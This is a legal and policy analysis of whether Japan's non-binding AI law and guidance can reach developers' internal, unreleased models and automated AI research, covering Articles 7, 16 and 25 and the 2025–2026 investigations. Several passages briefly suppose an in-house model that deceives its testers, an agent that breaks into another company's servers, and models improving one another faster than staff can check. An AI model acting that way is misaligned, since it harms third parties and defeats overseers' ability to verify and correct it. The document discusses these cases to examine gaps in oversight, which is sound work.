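# Can Japan's non-binding AI rules reach AI developers' internal research?

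## How Japan steers AI companies without penalties

Japan governs artificial intelligence (AI) through a promotion law, voluntary guidelines, and older general statutes that also apply to AI. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed in May 2025, contains no penalties. Two ministries publish the voluntary guidelines, called the AI Guidelines for Business. A public institute for AI safety, Japan AISI, studies how to evaluate AI systems but cannot require a company to hand one over. In November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would add duties and penalties to the Act. Until the Diet passes such a bill, no AI-specific law penalizes a company for refusing a government request about its AI.

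Under this arrangement, customers, newspapers and ministries that buy software can put pressure on a company whose chatbot has millions of users. It is less clear what the arrangement can do about a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, because that model has no customers and no launch.

### Requests that a company may refuse

Soft law means rules and guidance that authorities expect companies to follow but cannot enforce with sanctions. It includes guidelines for a whole industry. Japanese officials can also apply soft law to a single company through administrative guidance, which is a request or advice that the company can legally decline.

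The *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993, English text from Japanese Law Translation) governs administrative guidance. Article 2 defines this as guidance, recommendations, advice and other acts by which a public body, within its remit, seeks to have specified persons do something or refrain from it. The definition excludes "dispositions", which are exercises of public authority such as orders and licensing decisions. Under Article 32, officials must keep in mind that guidance takes effect "solely due to the voluntary cooperation of the subject person", and they must not disadvantage anyone for failing to follow it. Article 34 bars officials who cannot or do not intend to use a licensing power from hinting at that power to force compliance. Article 35 requires officials giving guidance to state its purpose, its content and who is responsible for it.

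Article 3 exempts guidance from all these rules when its direct purpose is to collect information that an agency needs for its duties. So if a ministry asks a developer what its models can do, only in order to find out, Article 32's ban on disadvantageous treatment does not apply. The request is still not an order, since guidance is by definition not a disposition, and the developer would have a duty to answer only if another statute imposed one. But the exemption removes a written protection in the situation where a government trying to understand AI research would most often approach a company.

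Companies often comply with Japan's voluntary AI guidelines even without penalties. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed Japan's approach in 2026. According to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, which summarises their explanation, the guidelines work as real constraints because Japan has a long habit of administrative guidance, companies worry about compliance and reputation, and ministries coordinate closely with organised business. The two researchers also cautioned that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare, high-impact events.

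Lawyers Inoue and Kamata (2025) observe in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* that non-binding guidelines may still influence how courts interpret the law, what government buyers ask for and how investors rate a company. They give an example from privacy law. In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, warned OpenAI about its transparency and safeguards. The warning had no legal force, but Inoue and Kamata say such warnings set a baseline for compliance. They add that, as of July 2025, the regulator had issued no further public warning and taken no specific enforcement action.

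All of these channels depend on someone outside the company noticing what it is doing. A model that never leaves the research department creates no dispute for a court to hear and no product for a customer to buy.

### Why the government chose this route

Japan considered binding duties for some AI developers before deciding to do without them. In May 2024 the government's AI Strategy Team published a paper on how to approach AI regulation, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), which sorted companies by role and risk. The team thought it best to avoid regulating low-risk developers, many of them start-ups and researchers. It asked whether a law should supplement the guidelines for developers of high-impact systems, such as large foundation models (general models that others adapt to many tasks). One option was "co-regulation", in which the law would set the basic duties on risk and disclosure, and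 a specialist body such as Japan AISI would work out the details with industry.

The government left the decision to the AI Institutional Study Group, which it set up in July 2024 under its expert panel on AI, the AI Strategic Council. The group heard from 15 researchers, companies and other parties, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. On 26 December 2024 the council adopted a draft report, and The Japan Times (2024) reported that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told his government to bring legislation to parliament promptly. The final version, the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), or Interim Report, followed on 4 February 2025.

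According to the study group, a statute with penalties lets the authorities force compliance, which makes a rule more likely to take effect. But it may hold back the field it regulates, and because any rule that limits people's rights has to be clear, settling its scope takes time and leaves it inflexible. Guidelines can change as fast as the technology and do less damage to innovation, but they depend on what companies choose to do. The group also identified a middle option, roughly the one Japan adopted, in which a statute spells out companies' responsibilities without any penalty, on the theory that the wording alone has some disciplining effect.

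The group therefore concluded that, as a general rule, the government should respect companies' autonomy and regulate by law only where voluntary efforts cannot be expected to suffice. Where an existing law already covers a field, the government should use that law first. *Overviews of Interim Report*, the official English summary from the AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group, states the ambition to make Japan "the friendliest country in the world for developing and implementing AI". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interpreted the result as a preference for light regulation in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*.

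The study group wrote that Japanese companies are generally thought to be so conscientious about the law that a new regulation might make them hesitate more than it required. By this argument, the same trait makes soft law effective. The electronics industry association JEITA objected that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the character of domestic firms is a poor basis for the whole system. JEITA said it was not accusing foreign firms of lower ethics. SoftBank said more bluntly that some foreign operators might weigh the risk of penalties against the profit and move into grey areas. Both comments appear in the consultation results published by the panel's secretariat, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025).

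The consultation drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 of them from individuals. Individuals mostly wrote about copyright, deepfakes and false information, and many wanted regulation with penalties because they thought existing laws and guidelines were too weak. Companies and associations mostly asked the government to keep investigations and certification from becoming a burden or exposing trade secrets. The final report kept the light approach, but the group added examples of what government guidelines should cover, such as developers' efforts to reduce inappropriate outputs.

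The policy of using existing laws first leaves a gap, which the study group recorded in its table of AI risks and the laws relevant to each. The table lists the penal code for computer viruses, for instance, and product liability for a malfunctioning self-driving car. For the risk that humans lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do varied tasks at a human level), the entry is "none". JEITA had suggested that any new legislation concentrate on risks of this sort, and the secretariat noted the suggestion for future policy work.

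The group did want the law to provide for government fact-finding. It recommended that the government survey how companies develop, provide and use AI. If AI used in Japan caused, or seemed likely to cause, a serious problem such as a violation of people's rights, the group said the government should establish the facts, give guidance and advice where needed, and tell the public what it learned. The government would need information from companies in Japan and abroad to do this, so the group called for a legal basis for requesting their cooperation. Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act now provides for such investigation and guidance.

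If the law should step in only where voluntary effort falls short, someone has to know where that happens. A government that cannot see what AI companies do internally has no good way to tell whether its case for soft law still holds.

### The bodies and the dates

The Prime Minister leads the AI Strategic Headquarters, Japan's top AI policy body, and all cabinet ministers belong to it. According to The Japan Times, its tasks are to draw up a basic plan on AI and guidelines for appropriate use. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and cabinet on matters that cut across ministries, handles the Act and hosts the working group now reviewing the Act. Two ministries publish the AI Guidelines for Business: METI, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and MIC, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which is part of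 a public agency called the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), develops evaluation methods and technical guidance.

The main events run as follows.

- February 2024: the government sets up Japan AISI.
- April 2024: METI and MIC publish version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business. Version 1.1 follows in March 2025, according to a timeline from CSIS (2025).
- 4 February 2025: the study group's final interim report appears.
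- 28 February 2025: the government submits its AI bill to the Diet, as Matsushita, in *Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Japan*, notes.
- 28 May 2025: the Diet passes the bill. The Act comes fully into force on 1 September, including the provisions on the AI Strategic Headquarters, by the dates in Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the official page on the law.
- 23 December 2025: the government issues its first AI Basic Plan, which Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), a Tokyo law firm, summarised for clients. A second plan follows in July 2026.
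- October 2026: the Cabinet Office's working group begins reviewing the Act.
- 27 November 2026: the outline of a bill to strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties becomes public, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

### Models that never leave the company

Internal use means a developer using a model inside the company, without offering that use to outsiders. The model can be the developer's own or another company's. Examples include an engineer having an unreleased model write code and a team running a thousand copies of that model overnight to test ideas for its successor.

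The second example is also a case of automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out steps of AI research, such as forming ideas, writing code, running experiments, and writing papers. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, builds systems that do this. Automated AI research overlaps with internal use, but a company can also use a model internally for other work, such as bookkeeping, or sell automated research as a service.

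Many AI rules apply when a system is sold or released. The European Union's AI Act, as the study group summarised it, requires the developer of a high-risk system to have it assessed before it goes on the market. This gives the duty a clear starting point, but a company that trains a model and only runs it in-house never reaches it. If the company later releases the model, the duty applies only after months in which the model may already have been in use, and the version on sale may be weaker than the one the researchers keep.

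Rules can also start from the computation used in training. An American executive order of October 2023, for example, directed developers to report to the government on the training and development of potential dual-use models (models with both civilian and military uses) that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The duty applied even if nobody outside the developer ever used the model. A new administration revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The study group doubted such thresholds because some highly capable models no longer depend on scale.

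The group focused mainly on products and wanted government guidelines for AI in wide general use. It advised restraint on sharing information between developers, providers and users, partly because research often involves company secrets and partly because a system at the research stage is not yet in actual use. The second reason holds for most technology, but not for automated AI research, where developers already use unreleased models to do the research. The group acknowledged in its report that research and application can run almost in parallel, but it took this as a reason for better coordination within government and did not reconsider what developers should disclose.

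### Four questions for any instrument

Whether a rule reaches this kind of work depends on four things, and a rule can pass on three of them and still fail.

*Person* refers to whom the rule covers, and the labels can mislead. In the study group's scheme, an "AI user" is somebody who uses a system or service that another party supplies. A laboratory running its own unreleased model therefore counts only as a developer, and a rule for users in this sense would not cover it.

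A rule's *activity* is the conduct it covers, which might be training a model, providing a service or using AI in business. A single company may do all three.

*Trigger*: what sets the state in motion? It could be a release, a threshold, an accident, or simply an official's decision to ask.

*Refusal*: what follows if the company says no?

An agency can address administrative guidance to any company, about any activity within the agency's remit, including internal research. On paper, that gives guidance a wider reach than most binding rules. But guidance begins only when an official decides to make a request, and the official has to know that there is something to ask about. If the company then declines, the guidance itself gives the official no way to insist.

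## The AI Promotion Act: who must cooperate and what Article 16 allows

The AI Promotion Act has 28 articles, most of which assign tasks to the government, such as funding research, sharing computing facilities and drawing up a national plan. Two articles matter most to a company that runs an unreleased model for its own research. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with the government, and Article 16 directs the government to study what is happening in AI and act on its findings. Both took effect on the day the Act was promulgated, which the Cabinet Office's page on the Act gives as 4 June 2025. Article 25 separately allows the AI Strategic Headquarters to ask for cooperation.

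Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), the official English version, is a loose translation in places. Only the Japanese text, printed beside it in the bilingual edition, has legal force. The Cabinet Office drafted the bill and explained it in briefings to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which examines government bills before they reach the cabinet. These briefings, from November 2024 to January 2025, are not binding, but they show what officials expected each clause to do.

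### What counts as AI under the Act

Article 2 defines "artificial intelligence-related technology" by what the technology does. The definition covers technology needed to replace the human abilities of cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, and technology for information systems that use it to process input and output a result. It doesn't depend on whether anyone has released or sold a model, how many people use it, or how much computation went into training it, so it includes a model used only inside the research department.

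The definition also covers the tools for building AI. In the January 2025 briefing, the Cabinet Office gave machine learning and natural language processing as examples of the first half of the definition, and chips that speed up training and methods of cleaning training data as examples of the second. The Bureau asked why the definition needed to mention output. The Cabinet Office replied on 20 January that some important AI techniques concern output, such as watermarks and guardrails (safeguards that hold back improper output), and that outputs range from images to control signals for robots. That answer doesn't limit output to what leaves the company, so code that a model writes for an in-house experiment is also output.

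Officials had earlier expected to cover only AI technology aimed at practical application, according to a note beside a diagram in the November and December 2024 briefings. The January version omits the note, and the Act has no such limit. Article 11, for instance, covers everything from basic research to research for practical application. Even with the limit, automated AI research would probably have been covered, because a company that has a model design its experiments is already putting that model to practical use.

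Article 3(4) is the closest the Act comes to a rule about openness in research. It requires measures for "ensuring transparency in the process of research and development, and utilization", because researching or using AI for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods may encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to the public. But the clause names no company that must be transparent, and its Japanese word for measures, *shisaku*, is the one Article 4 uses for the government's own policies, so the duty falls on the state.

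In one of the drafters' examples of misconduct, a developer with a wrongful purpose trains a model on ways of making computer viruses, so that people without expertise can produce malware. In another, which the drafters classed as an inappropriate method, a developer knowingly leaves a pirate site in its training data and neglects to stop the model from producing near-copies of existing works. Their examples of transparency and related measures were watermarks on AI output, controls on personal information, and telling the people concerned how a developer collects its data. These measures protect people outside the company from what a model has learned or produces. The government would not learn from them which models a developer runs in-house or what it uses those models for.

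Officials justified the clause partly by pointing to public unease, which they blamed for Japan's slow uptake of AI. In a 2024 poll they cited, about 80 percent of people who had used AI were more hopeful than worried about its spread, while about 70 percent of those who had not used it were more worried than hopeful.

In explaining Article 11, they also wrote that large American technology companies dominate basic AI research and keep the information unpublished. They took this as a reason for Japan to support more basic research of its own, but not to ask those companies for access to theirs.

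### Research institutes, business operators and companies that are both

The Act sets different levels of duty for different private parties. Under Article 6, research and development institutes are to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, and Article 8 has similar wording for citizens, but under Article 7, utilization business operators "must cooperate".

An institute can be a university, one of the public research corporations listed in another statute (the drafters counted 36), or any other body that researches and develops AI. The drafters included private research bodies in this last group, so a company's laboratory can qualify.

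An operator is anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or who otherwise intends to use AI in business activities. The drafters chose the word "intend" because they saw no need to separate existing users from future ones. They described products and services as typical examples and worded the rest broadly to cover other uses. The official English translation refers to people who intend to utilize "other" AI-related technology, which wrongly suggests a different kind of technology, since the Japanese has no such word there. A bank that uses a chatbot for its paperwork is an operator, and so is a developer that uses a model to write its code, even if neither offers AI to customers.

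A company can be both an institute and an operator. The drafters wrote in the November and December briefings that an institute that uses AI for research and development may also be an operator, and gave the example of a university using AI to speed up drug discovery or materials research. They said they had deliberately not excluded institutes from the definition of operators because the distinction between the two was relative. The January briefing does not repeat the passage, but the enacted definition also contains no such exclusion.

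The drafters' example concerns AI applied to another science, but the definition is the same when the science is AI itself. By their reasoning, a company that automates its own AI research is both an institute, because it develops AI, and an operator, because it uses AI to do so.

Article 7 applies to a company as a whole, so an operator's duty to cooperate is not limited to the department that deals with customers. A company that already sells a chatbot therefore cannot exclude its research by arguing that research alone is not a "business activity", a term the Act leaves undefined. That argument has some merit for a university laboratory, but less for a company with no products whose whole business is to develop AI. A corporate group could move its research into a separate subsidiary, but the subsidiary would still be an operator if it used AI in its own business.

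Universities also get a protection that companies lack. When the national or local government makes or carries out AI policies involving universities, Article 6(2) requires it to respect researchers' independence and consider the other characteristics of university research. The drafters noted that the Basic Act on Education already gives universities autonomy, and said they included the clause to be safe. The protection could matter in a joint project if the university holds the records, because the university need only "endeavor" to help and officials must respect its researchers' independence.

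Classifying a company as an operator matters less in practice than the wording suggests. It gives officials firmer text to cite when they ask for help, but no additional power if the company refuses.

### The four parts of Article 16

Article 16 is a single long sentence in Japanese, and its grammatical subject is the state. It gives the government tasks and does not itself order companies to do anything. Only some of those tasks require that someone has already suffered harm.

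| Task | Is a harm needed? | What officials expected in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information on trends in AI research, development and use, in Japan and abroad | No | Questionnaires about research, and about how public bodies and businesses use AI |
| Analyse cases in which citizens' rights or interests were infringed, and consider countermeasures | Yes, and it must already have happened | An investigation of the case, with countermeasures based on the findings |
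| Carry out other studies that help to promote AI | No | No separate explanation |
| Give guidance, advice and information, and take other necessary measures | No, but the government must act on the results of its studies | Public warnings, new promotion policies and reviews of existing rules |

The task of analysing cases applies only when somebody has researched, developed or used AI for a wrongful purpose or by an inappropriate method, and citizens' rights or interests have been infringed in connection with it. The English text requires the infringement to be "due to" the misconduct. The Japanese is a little looser, closer to "accompanying", but it clearly requires that the infringement has already taken place.

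The December briefing described an earlier, broader version that allowed inquiries into both events that infringed people's rights and the risk of such events, as the study group had recommended. By January, the draft article no longer covered the risk, and officials did not explain why in their briefing.

In-house research can still meet the narrower test. A developer that unlawfully copies books to train a model may infringe authors' rights before it releases anything. An in-house agent that broke into another company's servers would also cause an infringement. Even if its developer had no wrongful purpose, poor safeguards could count as an inappropriate method, since the drafters' pirate-site example depends partly on a failure to take precautions.

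Other dangers would not meet Article 16's condition that someone's rights have already been infringed. If a company's models were improving one another faster than its staff could check the results, but nobody's rights had yet been infringed, there would be no case to analyse. The same is true of a model that has learned to deceive its testers but has not yet harmed anyone. If the worry about automated AI research is sudden, large-scale harm, a power that can be used only after an infringement comes too late to prevent it.

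For these dangers, the government would have to rely on trend surveys or its other studies, neither of which requires a harm. Both must contribute to promoting AI, because the Japanese sentence presents trend surveys and case analyses as examples of studies that do so. This requirement is easy to meet. The drafters believed that worry about risk was holding back the use of AI, so an inquiry that helped reduce a risk could count as promotion.

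A trend survey could therefore ask developers whether they use unreleased models for research, how much of the work the models do and who supervises them. Article 16 does not limit the questions to products on sale, and its text includes "research and development" as well as "utilization". The drafters, though, described a questionnaire about general practice. A company might reply that it uses AI to support its engineers, which could be true whether its staff ask a chatbot for help or its models run most of the experiments. The Act sets no penalty for a vague or even false answer.

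The government can issue guidance based on any of these studies. If a survey showed that several developers let models run experiments unsupervised, officials could advise those developers to supervise the experiments and would not have to wait for an accident first. Article 16 also extends guidance and information to "other people" besides institutes and operators, which could include a data centre that rents computers to a developer.

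The phrase "other necessary measures" is a poor basis for reading a power to issue orders into the Act. It comes at the end of a list of mild measures, and the drafters' examples are milder still. A rule that limits people's rights has to be clear, and a company cannot tell from a general phrase at the end of a clause about research what the government could order it to do or how it could object.

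The process also has no automatic trigger, so officials have to decide to start it. The Act does not require anyone to notify the government of a new model or report an accident, and it sets no threshold of size or capability. The next section covers what officials have looked into since 2025.

### Asking for cooperation under Article 25

The Act expressly provides for document requests only to public bodies. Article 25(1) lets the AI Strategic Headquarters request materials, opinions, explanations and other cooperation from the heads of government agencies, local governments and incorporated administrative agencies, and from the representatives of special public corporations. The drafters mentioned the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology and the IPA, among others.

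Article 25(2) covers everyone else, including companies. The Headquarters must find their cooperation "particularly necessary" for its work, a stricter condition than the necessity required in the first paragraph. It may *motomeru* (request or call for) cooperation from a public body, but may only *irai suru* (ask for) it from a private one. The second paragraph does not mention materials or explanations, but "necessary cooperation" is broad enough to include them, so the Headquarters could ask a developer for its internal safety tests.

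The drafters probably did not have such letters in mind. In the January briefing, they described Article 25(2) as a supplement for cases where the first paragraph was not enough. They expected the Headquarters to use it to bring in outside knowledge, for example through hearings with experts, and cited near-identical clauses in the Intellectual Property Basic Act and the Basic Act on Ocean Policy. Experts invited to a hearing usually want to contribute, but a company may not want to answer officials' questions about its most valuable unreleased model.

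The Headquarters' assigned tasks also limit what it can ask for. Article 20 assigns it the basic plan on AI and the planning and coordination of other important AI policies, so a request about automated research would have to serve one of those tasks. The government could easily meet this condition by putting the subject in the plan, but the Headquarters has no general remit to inspect companies.

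The Headquarters could obtain a developer's test results indirectly if Japan AISI already had them. It could request them from the head of the IPA, which houses AISI, under the stronger first paragraph of Article 16. But it could obtain only what the company had chosen to share, and a developer that foresaw such requests might share less.

No clause of the Act expressly lets officials demand documents from a company, enter its premises, question its staff or test its models. The Act also doesn't require developers to record how they use their models internally, so even a cooperative company may have little to hand over.

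### Whether the duty to cooperate binds

Law firms disagree about whether the Act requires companies to follow the government's guidance or imposes only non-binding duties. The disagreement comes largely from Article 7, which uses the words "must cooperate" even though the Act contains no sanctions.

There is a reasonable textual argument for the stricter reading. Article 7 requires operators to cooperate with measures that the government implements under Article 4, meaning its policies for promoting AI research, development and use. Article 16 is in the chapter headed "Basic Measures", so a survey under that article and the guidance that follows from it are plausibly among the measures with which operators must cooperate. The government's one-page overview of the Act also says, without qualification, that businesses must cooperate with the policies of the state and other public bodies.

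The choice of verb was also deliberate. The Bureau asked the Cabinet Office to explain why operators "must" cooperate. In the January briefing, officials had stressed operators' role in carrying research into society. In their reply of 20 January, they gave a different reason: operators expect to profit from uses of AI that can also help criminals, leak personal information or infringe copyright, so there "may" be a responsibility to cooperate with measures for its proper use. This is closer to a reason for regulation, and it would apply to a company that profits from its in-house models as much as to one that sells them. But officials put it tentatively and did not say what would happen to an operator that refused.

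Cooperating with a policy also does not require obeying every piece of advice issued under it. A developer that answers a survey, meets officials and explains why it will not change its practice has cooperated in an ordinary sense of the word. Japan's general law on administrative procedure makes compliance with guidance voluntary, and the AI Promotion Act does not override that rule. The Act therefore does not require companies to follow guidance.

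The duty is non-binding in the sense that it can't be enforced, but Article 7 uses "must" where Articles 6 and 8 use "endeavor". An operator that ignored every government letter would breach Article 7, though the Act attaches no consequence to that. The Act also doesn't specify how much help is enough, or by when, so a breach would be hard to establish except in the plainest cases. The drafters classed the bill as a *rinenhō*, a law that sets out principles for policy, and modelled it on a 2014 statute promoting health and medical research.

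The best evidence that the Act does not compel companies to follow guidance comes from two Diet committees. When a committee approves a bill, it may attach a supplementary resolution telling the government how it wants the law carried out. These resolutions are political instructions and do not change the statute. On 24 April 2025, the lower house's Cabinet Committee adopted one asking the government to study effective measures against operators that ignore guidance on matters that may pose serious risks. The upper house's committee made a similar request on 27 May, which also covered overseas operators. Legislators would have had little reason to ask for this if they thought the bill already made guidance binding.

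But both committees also told the government to protect operators' trade secrets when it investigates or advises them, and to avoid excessive burdens or demands for disclosure. Officials can learn a good deal about a chatbot on public sale without asking for trade secrets, because they can use the product. With in-house research, the information they want may itself be a trade secret. A developer could cite the resolutions when it declines to describe how its models design experiments, and an official who wanted the answer would have to argue that the burden was not excessive.

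The upper house committee wanted officials to gather information quickly from operators and users of AI services. It also wanted interested parties to share information in normal times, so that the government could detect accidents and possible accidents early. This brings back some of the concern with risk that had dropped out of the draft of Article 16. However, users can report only on services they use, so no outside user will notice a fault in a model used only by its developer's staff.

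Neither committee mentioned internal use, but both called for research on alignment, meaning work to make AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. They also asked the government to consider risk-based regulation if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The Act's review clause is consistent with that request, and the government discusses penalties in its 2026 plan to revise the Act.

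### Whether the government may name companies

Some law firms have also advised that the government may publish the names of companies. No article mentions this, so the power, if it exists, has to come from the end of Article 16, under which the government provides information to institutes, operators and "other people" and takes other necessary measures. Those other people can include the public, and the drafters expected the government to issue public warnings about cases that might infringe citizens' rights. A warning about a fraudulent voice-cloning service, for example, would be of little use if it didn't name the service.

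The wording therefore supports naming a company when the name is part of a finding the public needs, but gives much less support to naming one as punishment for declining advice. Article 16 lets the government act on the results of its studies, and a refusal is not in itself a finding that anyone has misused AI. Naming a company for refusing would also invite a challenge under the ban on disadvantageous treatment in administrative procedure law.

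That ban does not cover requests made only to gather information. If the government surveyed developers about their in-house models and published a table of the answers, with "no reply" beside one company's name, it could argue that it was merely reporting the results of a trend survey. The drafters did not discuss such a table in their January briefing, and the resolutions' warnings about trade secrets and excessive disclosure would count against publishing detailed answers. But a list of who replied need not reveal how anyone's research works, and of the measures the text can plausibly support, it is the most likely to put pressure on a developer with no product on the market.

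## What the government has asked AI companies since 2025, and who answered

The government began its first studies under Article 16 before it set up the AI Strategic Headquarters. Since then, officials have interviewed makers of hiring software, asked X to restrict an image generator and called on AI companies to publish how they gather training data. All of these requests concerned products that people outside the company could use. X had not replied when the responsible minister described the request to reporters. In November 2026, the working group wrote that some companies had not cooperated with an Article 16 investigation.

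### The first studies under Article 16

In September 2025, the Cabinet Office presented early results from two studies, one on AI that makes sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) and one on AI in hiring and staff appraisal.

For the deepfake study, investigators checked about 50 web apps that reportedly could produce sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still did. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the cloud companies hosting the apps had suspended them or told their makers to disable the function because they broke the terms of service. Downloadable apps were harder to deal with. Investigators counted at least 10,000 that generate images or video, some of which can make sexual deepfakes, and these apps keep working once downloaded. Circulating guides made them easy enough for secondary school pupils to use.

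Officials needed no cooperation from the makers for most of this, because anyone can open a web app and try it. They did much worse at tracing where the images went. A non-profit group that helps victims told them that people mostly shared the images in closed online communities, and officials conceded that they had probably not grasped the full extent of the spread. A company's research department is also closed to outsiders, and is better guarded than those communities. Cloud companies would be of limited help there too, because having a model run experiments would not normally break their terms of service, and a developer with its own computers doesn't need a cloud company to host its work.

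The hiring study depended more on companies' goodwill. Officials interviewed several leading developers of personnel software, who described their measures for fairness and transparency, and several companies that used such software, who said that people made the final decisions. The officials found no major problem, but warned that many other firms had started to sell AI interview systems and that some of them might pay too little attention to fairness. A voluntary survey of in-house AI research could easily have the same weakness, with the most careful developers giving the fullest answers.

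The summary also mentions a labour union that asked an employer, during collective bargaining, to disclose how it planned to use AI in staff appraisals. The union then took the matter to Tokyo's labour relations commission as an unfair labour practice. The two sides settled in 2024, after the employer said that it would disclose information properly and that people would make the final judgement. The union knew about the plans because its members worked there, and labour law gave it somewhere to complain. Engineers who worry about an unreleased model may know just as much, but the AI Promotion Act gives them no comparable forum.

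### Sora 2 and Grok

Sora 2 is OpenAI's model for generating video with sound. On 10 October 2025, the minister for intellectual property strategy issued a statement on whether it complied with copyright rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan* (2025), an entry in a database of government measures. The database lists the statement under copyright protection, so it is weak evidence that anyone had opened an Article 16 investigation. The model was also already public. Copyright complaints about a model often concern its training, which happens inside the company, but rights holders usually find out from the finished product's output.

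The request to X in January 2026 is better documented. Users of X had been using Grok, an AI service built into the platform, to alter photographs of real people, often to sexualise them. On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, said that the government had called on X to take measures against this. The government also wanted X to report its plan for doing so, according to a Kyodo news agency report carried by Bernama (2026). Officials also sent X written questions about its safeguards against deepfakes and against images that violate people's privacy or intellectual property, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

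Onoda said that X had not responded by then, and that the government would promptly examine all options, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve (Reuters, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, 2026).

The AI Promotion Act was one of those options. Bernama reported that officials might issue guidance under the AI law if they saw no improvement, which suggests that their initial request was informal and not yet guidance under Article 16. The difference was small for X, since it could legally decline either.

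Late on 14 January, two days before Onoda spoke, Grok's developer xAI said it had made adjustments to stop users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Several other countries were pressing the company at the time, so it is hard to say how much Japan influenced the change. Invezz reported that officials still thought the new restrictions had not fully contained the risk.

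The government saw at least part of the change it wanted in xAI's product before it received any answer to its questions. It could not check a model used only inside the company that way. xAI was also responding to public anger about images that people could see, and unsafe practices in internal experiments would probably get no news coverage.

### Companies that did not cooperate

By spring 2026, some of the government's advisers doubted that Article 16 was strong enough. At an expert panel on 9 April, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, pointed out that the article provides only a voluntary framework for gathering information, and said that as AI became part of society's infrastructure, the challenge was to make guidance and advice more effective. The lawyer Atsushi Okada wanted to make fuller use of the existing law first. According to the minutes, he urged the government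 to use its investigative power quickly against serious infringements of rights, while also helping rights holders who were willing to license their work. Both men later joined the working group reviewing the Act.

The working group first met on 28 October. Its minutes don't identify the speakers, but 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report on the group's first two meetings, sets out the main opinions. One was that voluntary information gathering works in some places but not others, and that it may be time to require some disclosures by law. Another concerned whether Article 16 lets officials ask for reports when there is only a risk of an infringement.

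One speaker also observed that Japan's industry-specific laws regulate situations close to the use of AI and leave model development and experiments unregulated. In-house AI research is almost exactly that kind of work. The speaker meant binding law, though, and Article 16 at least lets officials ask about development.

On 18 November, the working group circulated an outline of its conclusions. It wrote that the state had conducted investigations under Article 16 but that, in some cases, operators had not cooperated. 日本時事新聞 noted that the group did not name the companies or identify the investigation.

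This is the best available evidence on whether the duty to cooperate works, but it is thin. It doesn't show how many companies officials approached, so we can't calculate a response rate. It also doesn't distinguish companies that refused outright from those that never replied or answered only in part. It is unclear whether the group meant X, because the January reports do not show that X stayed silent after 16 January, or that the questions to X were part of an Article 16 investigation. The group could just as plausibly have meant the makers of deepfake apps, some of whom may not have wanted to be found.

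Even so, the finding shows that some businesses did not cooperate, although Article 7 says they must. Officials may have dealt with those companies privately, but the outline did not name them. Instead, the working group cited the lack of cooperation as a reason to change the law and proposed penalties for companies that refuse to report.

The group's main worries were cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and AI that behaves unexpectedly. The requests to the makers of hiring software and to X were about much more familiar problems, so a developer might respond differently to questions about a model that can find security holes or one that designs its own successor. A company might take such questions more seriously than a letter about images, but answering them would also be riskier because the details could help a competitor or an attacker.

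Companies may be more forthcoming when they can speak in private and have something to gain. On 11 November, the working group heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the Japanese arms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office had asked how they saw the risks of AI, what they were doing about safety and what rules they thought necessary. It later put four of the papers on its website and marked those from Sakana AI and OpenAI as not public, according to 日本時事新聞. The government may therefore know more about these two companies than outsiders can tell.

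But a hearing of this kind is a poor substitute for an inquiry. The companies had a reason to attend, because they were helping to shape a law that might bind them, and the questions were broad enough to answer without describing any particular in-house model. The government has another informal channel to Sakana AI, whose chief operating officer, Ren Ito, sits on the expert panel. According to the minutes of the panel's November 2025 meeting, he said that building new models out of existing ones opened up opportunities that do not depend on scale. In April 2026, he said that companies were changing how they develop models by tightly coupling agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) with the models behind them. Officials can learn a lot from such remarks about where research is heading, but Ito made them as part of a case for more investment in Japanese AI, and he chose what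 to include.

### A code on training data

The government took a different approach with its code on training data, which addresses a whole industry. The code asks companies that offer generative AI to say how they collect their training data. An expert panel largely approved the draft in August 2026, and the government had adopted it by 1 September.

Under the draft, companies would publish an overview of the programs they use to collect data online and avoid collecting from pirate sites. They would also tell rights holders and users, on request and under certain conditions, whether the training data included copyrighted works. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, a Kyodo story, gives the example of a rights holder who finds AI-made content online that resembles their work and starts preparing a lawsuit. The code also covers foreign companies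 that provide AI systems or services in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026).

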